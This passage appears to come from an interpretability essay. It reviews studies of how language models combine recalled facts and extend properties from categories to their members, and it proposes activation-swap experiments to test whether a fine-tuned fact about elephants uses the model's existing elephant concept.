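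Part of the gap between recalling a fact and using it also exists in unedited models. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models without letting them reason in writing first. When the prompt contained the facts, the models combined up to three of them with at least 94% accuracy. When they had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy was only 37–64% for two facts and at most 12% for four, although they knew every fact individually. We should therefore compare how well a model infers the consequences of a new fact with how well it does this for old facts about the same subject. If it correctly answers only half of the questions about the consequences of old facts about elephants, the same score for the mint allergy is as good as we can expect.

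### Does a category pass new properties to its members?

If elephants are allergic to mint, African elephants should be too. Psychologists call this inference property inheritance. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested it in four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They told each model that a category had an invented property, such as that birds are "daxable", and asked whether something else had it too. The models had not been trained on the property, so the test was whether they could extend it using concepts they already had.

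A model could extend a property from birds to robins because robins are birds, or only because robins resemble birds. Category membership and similarity usually go together, so Rodriguez and colleagues included pairs where they don't. In a measure based on human judgments, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82), although only penguins are birds. On pairs chosen with this measure, the models correctly accepted members and rejected non-members 79–85% of the time. But they were also more likely to extend the property to similar things (correlation 0.59 to 0.68).

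Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activation that carries the judgment "B is a kind of A". They trained a rotation of the activation space to isolate a subspace, replaced its contents with those from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as expected. For example, if the contents from a prompt about birds and orchids replace those from a prompt about birds and robins, the answer should change from yes to no. Swaps in the best subspaces produced the expected answer 80–85% of the time, but only 63–67% on the difficult cases, which were members that don't resemble their category and non-members that do.

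They conclude that the models' representations of category membership and similarity are entangled. Some of the drop may come from the models' mistakes on the hard cases, since a perfect copy of a model's judgment would reproduce its errors. But those mistakes are also evidence that similarity affects their judgment.

In an attribute code, a new property of elephants should spread to other animals that share their attributes, such as rhinoceroses, while a separate label could restrict the property to elephants. The four models partly spread new properties and partly restrict them. Their sensitivity to categories does not prove that they have a separate label for each animal, because "is a bird" could itself be one of the attributes.

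Researchers could test whether fine-tuned facts use the same subspace by teaching a model about the mint allergy in training instead of in the prompt, then repeating the replacement. If changing "an African elephant is a kind of elephant" to "a trout is a kind of elephant" removed the allergy from the answer, the new fact would depend on the same judgment that passes on properties in the prompt.

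### One elephant concept or two?

Newgas's Scrabble example needs a small change to serve as a test, because a model could calculate the score from the letters of a name without using any concept of an elephant. Mehri and Schütze excluded two relations about spelling for a similar reason. Researchers could instead assign arbitrary scores to animals, as in the experiment with Paris and the crab, fine-tune a model on them, and compare its answers about elephants' scores with its answers about elephants' fear of mice.

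| Test in the fine-tuned model | One elephant concept with an added circuit | Two elephant concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the elephant direction that the mice circuit reads with the giraffe direction | The answers about mice and the score both change | Only the answer about mice changes |
| Copy the elephant activation from a text about scores into a text about fears | The model still answers "mice" | The model no longer answers "mice" |
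| Ask about the largest land animal without naming it | The score is right about as often as old facts are | Old facts are right much more often than the score |

The third test is the weakest, because the new fact could be in the wrong layers. The first is more direct, but a model with no separate label for elephants could also pass it, because replacing "grey and big and mammal" with a giraffe's attributes would affect both circuits. The researcher should therefore replace only the label component. If both answers change, the two circuits read the same label. If neither changes, both circuits may rely on attributes, or the researcher may have misidentified the label.

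The replacement also has to cover both routes a model uses to retrieve new facts. Suppose the researcher changes the activation only at the word "elephant", but an attention head has already copied the animal's identity to the last token, where a late MLP block retrieves the score. The score would stay the same while the answer about mice changed, which would look like evidence of two concepts. Repeating the replacement at the last token would show whether the score depended on the same elephant direction there.
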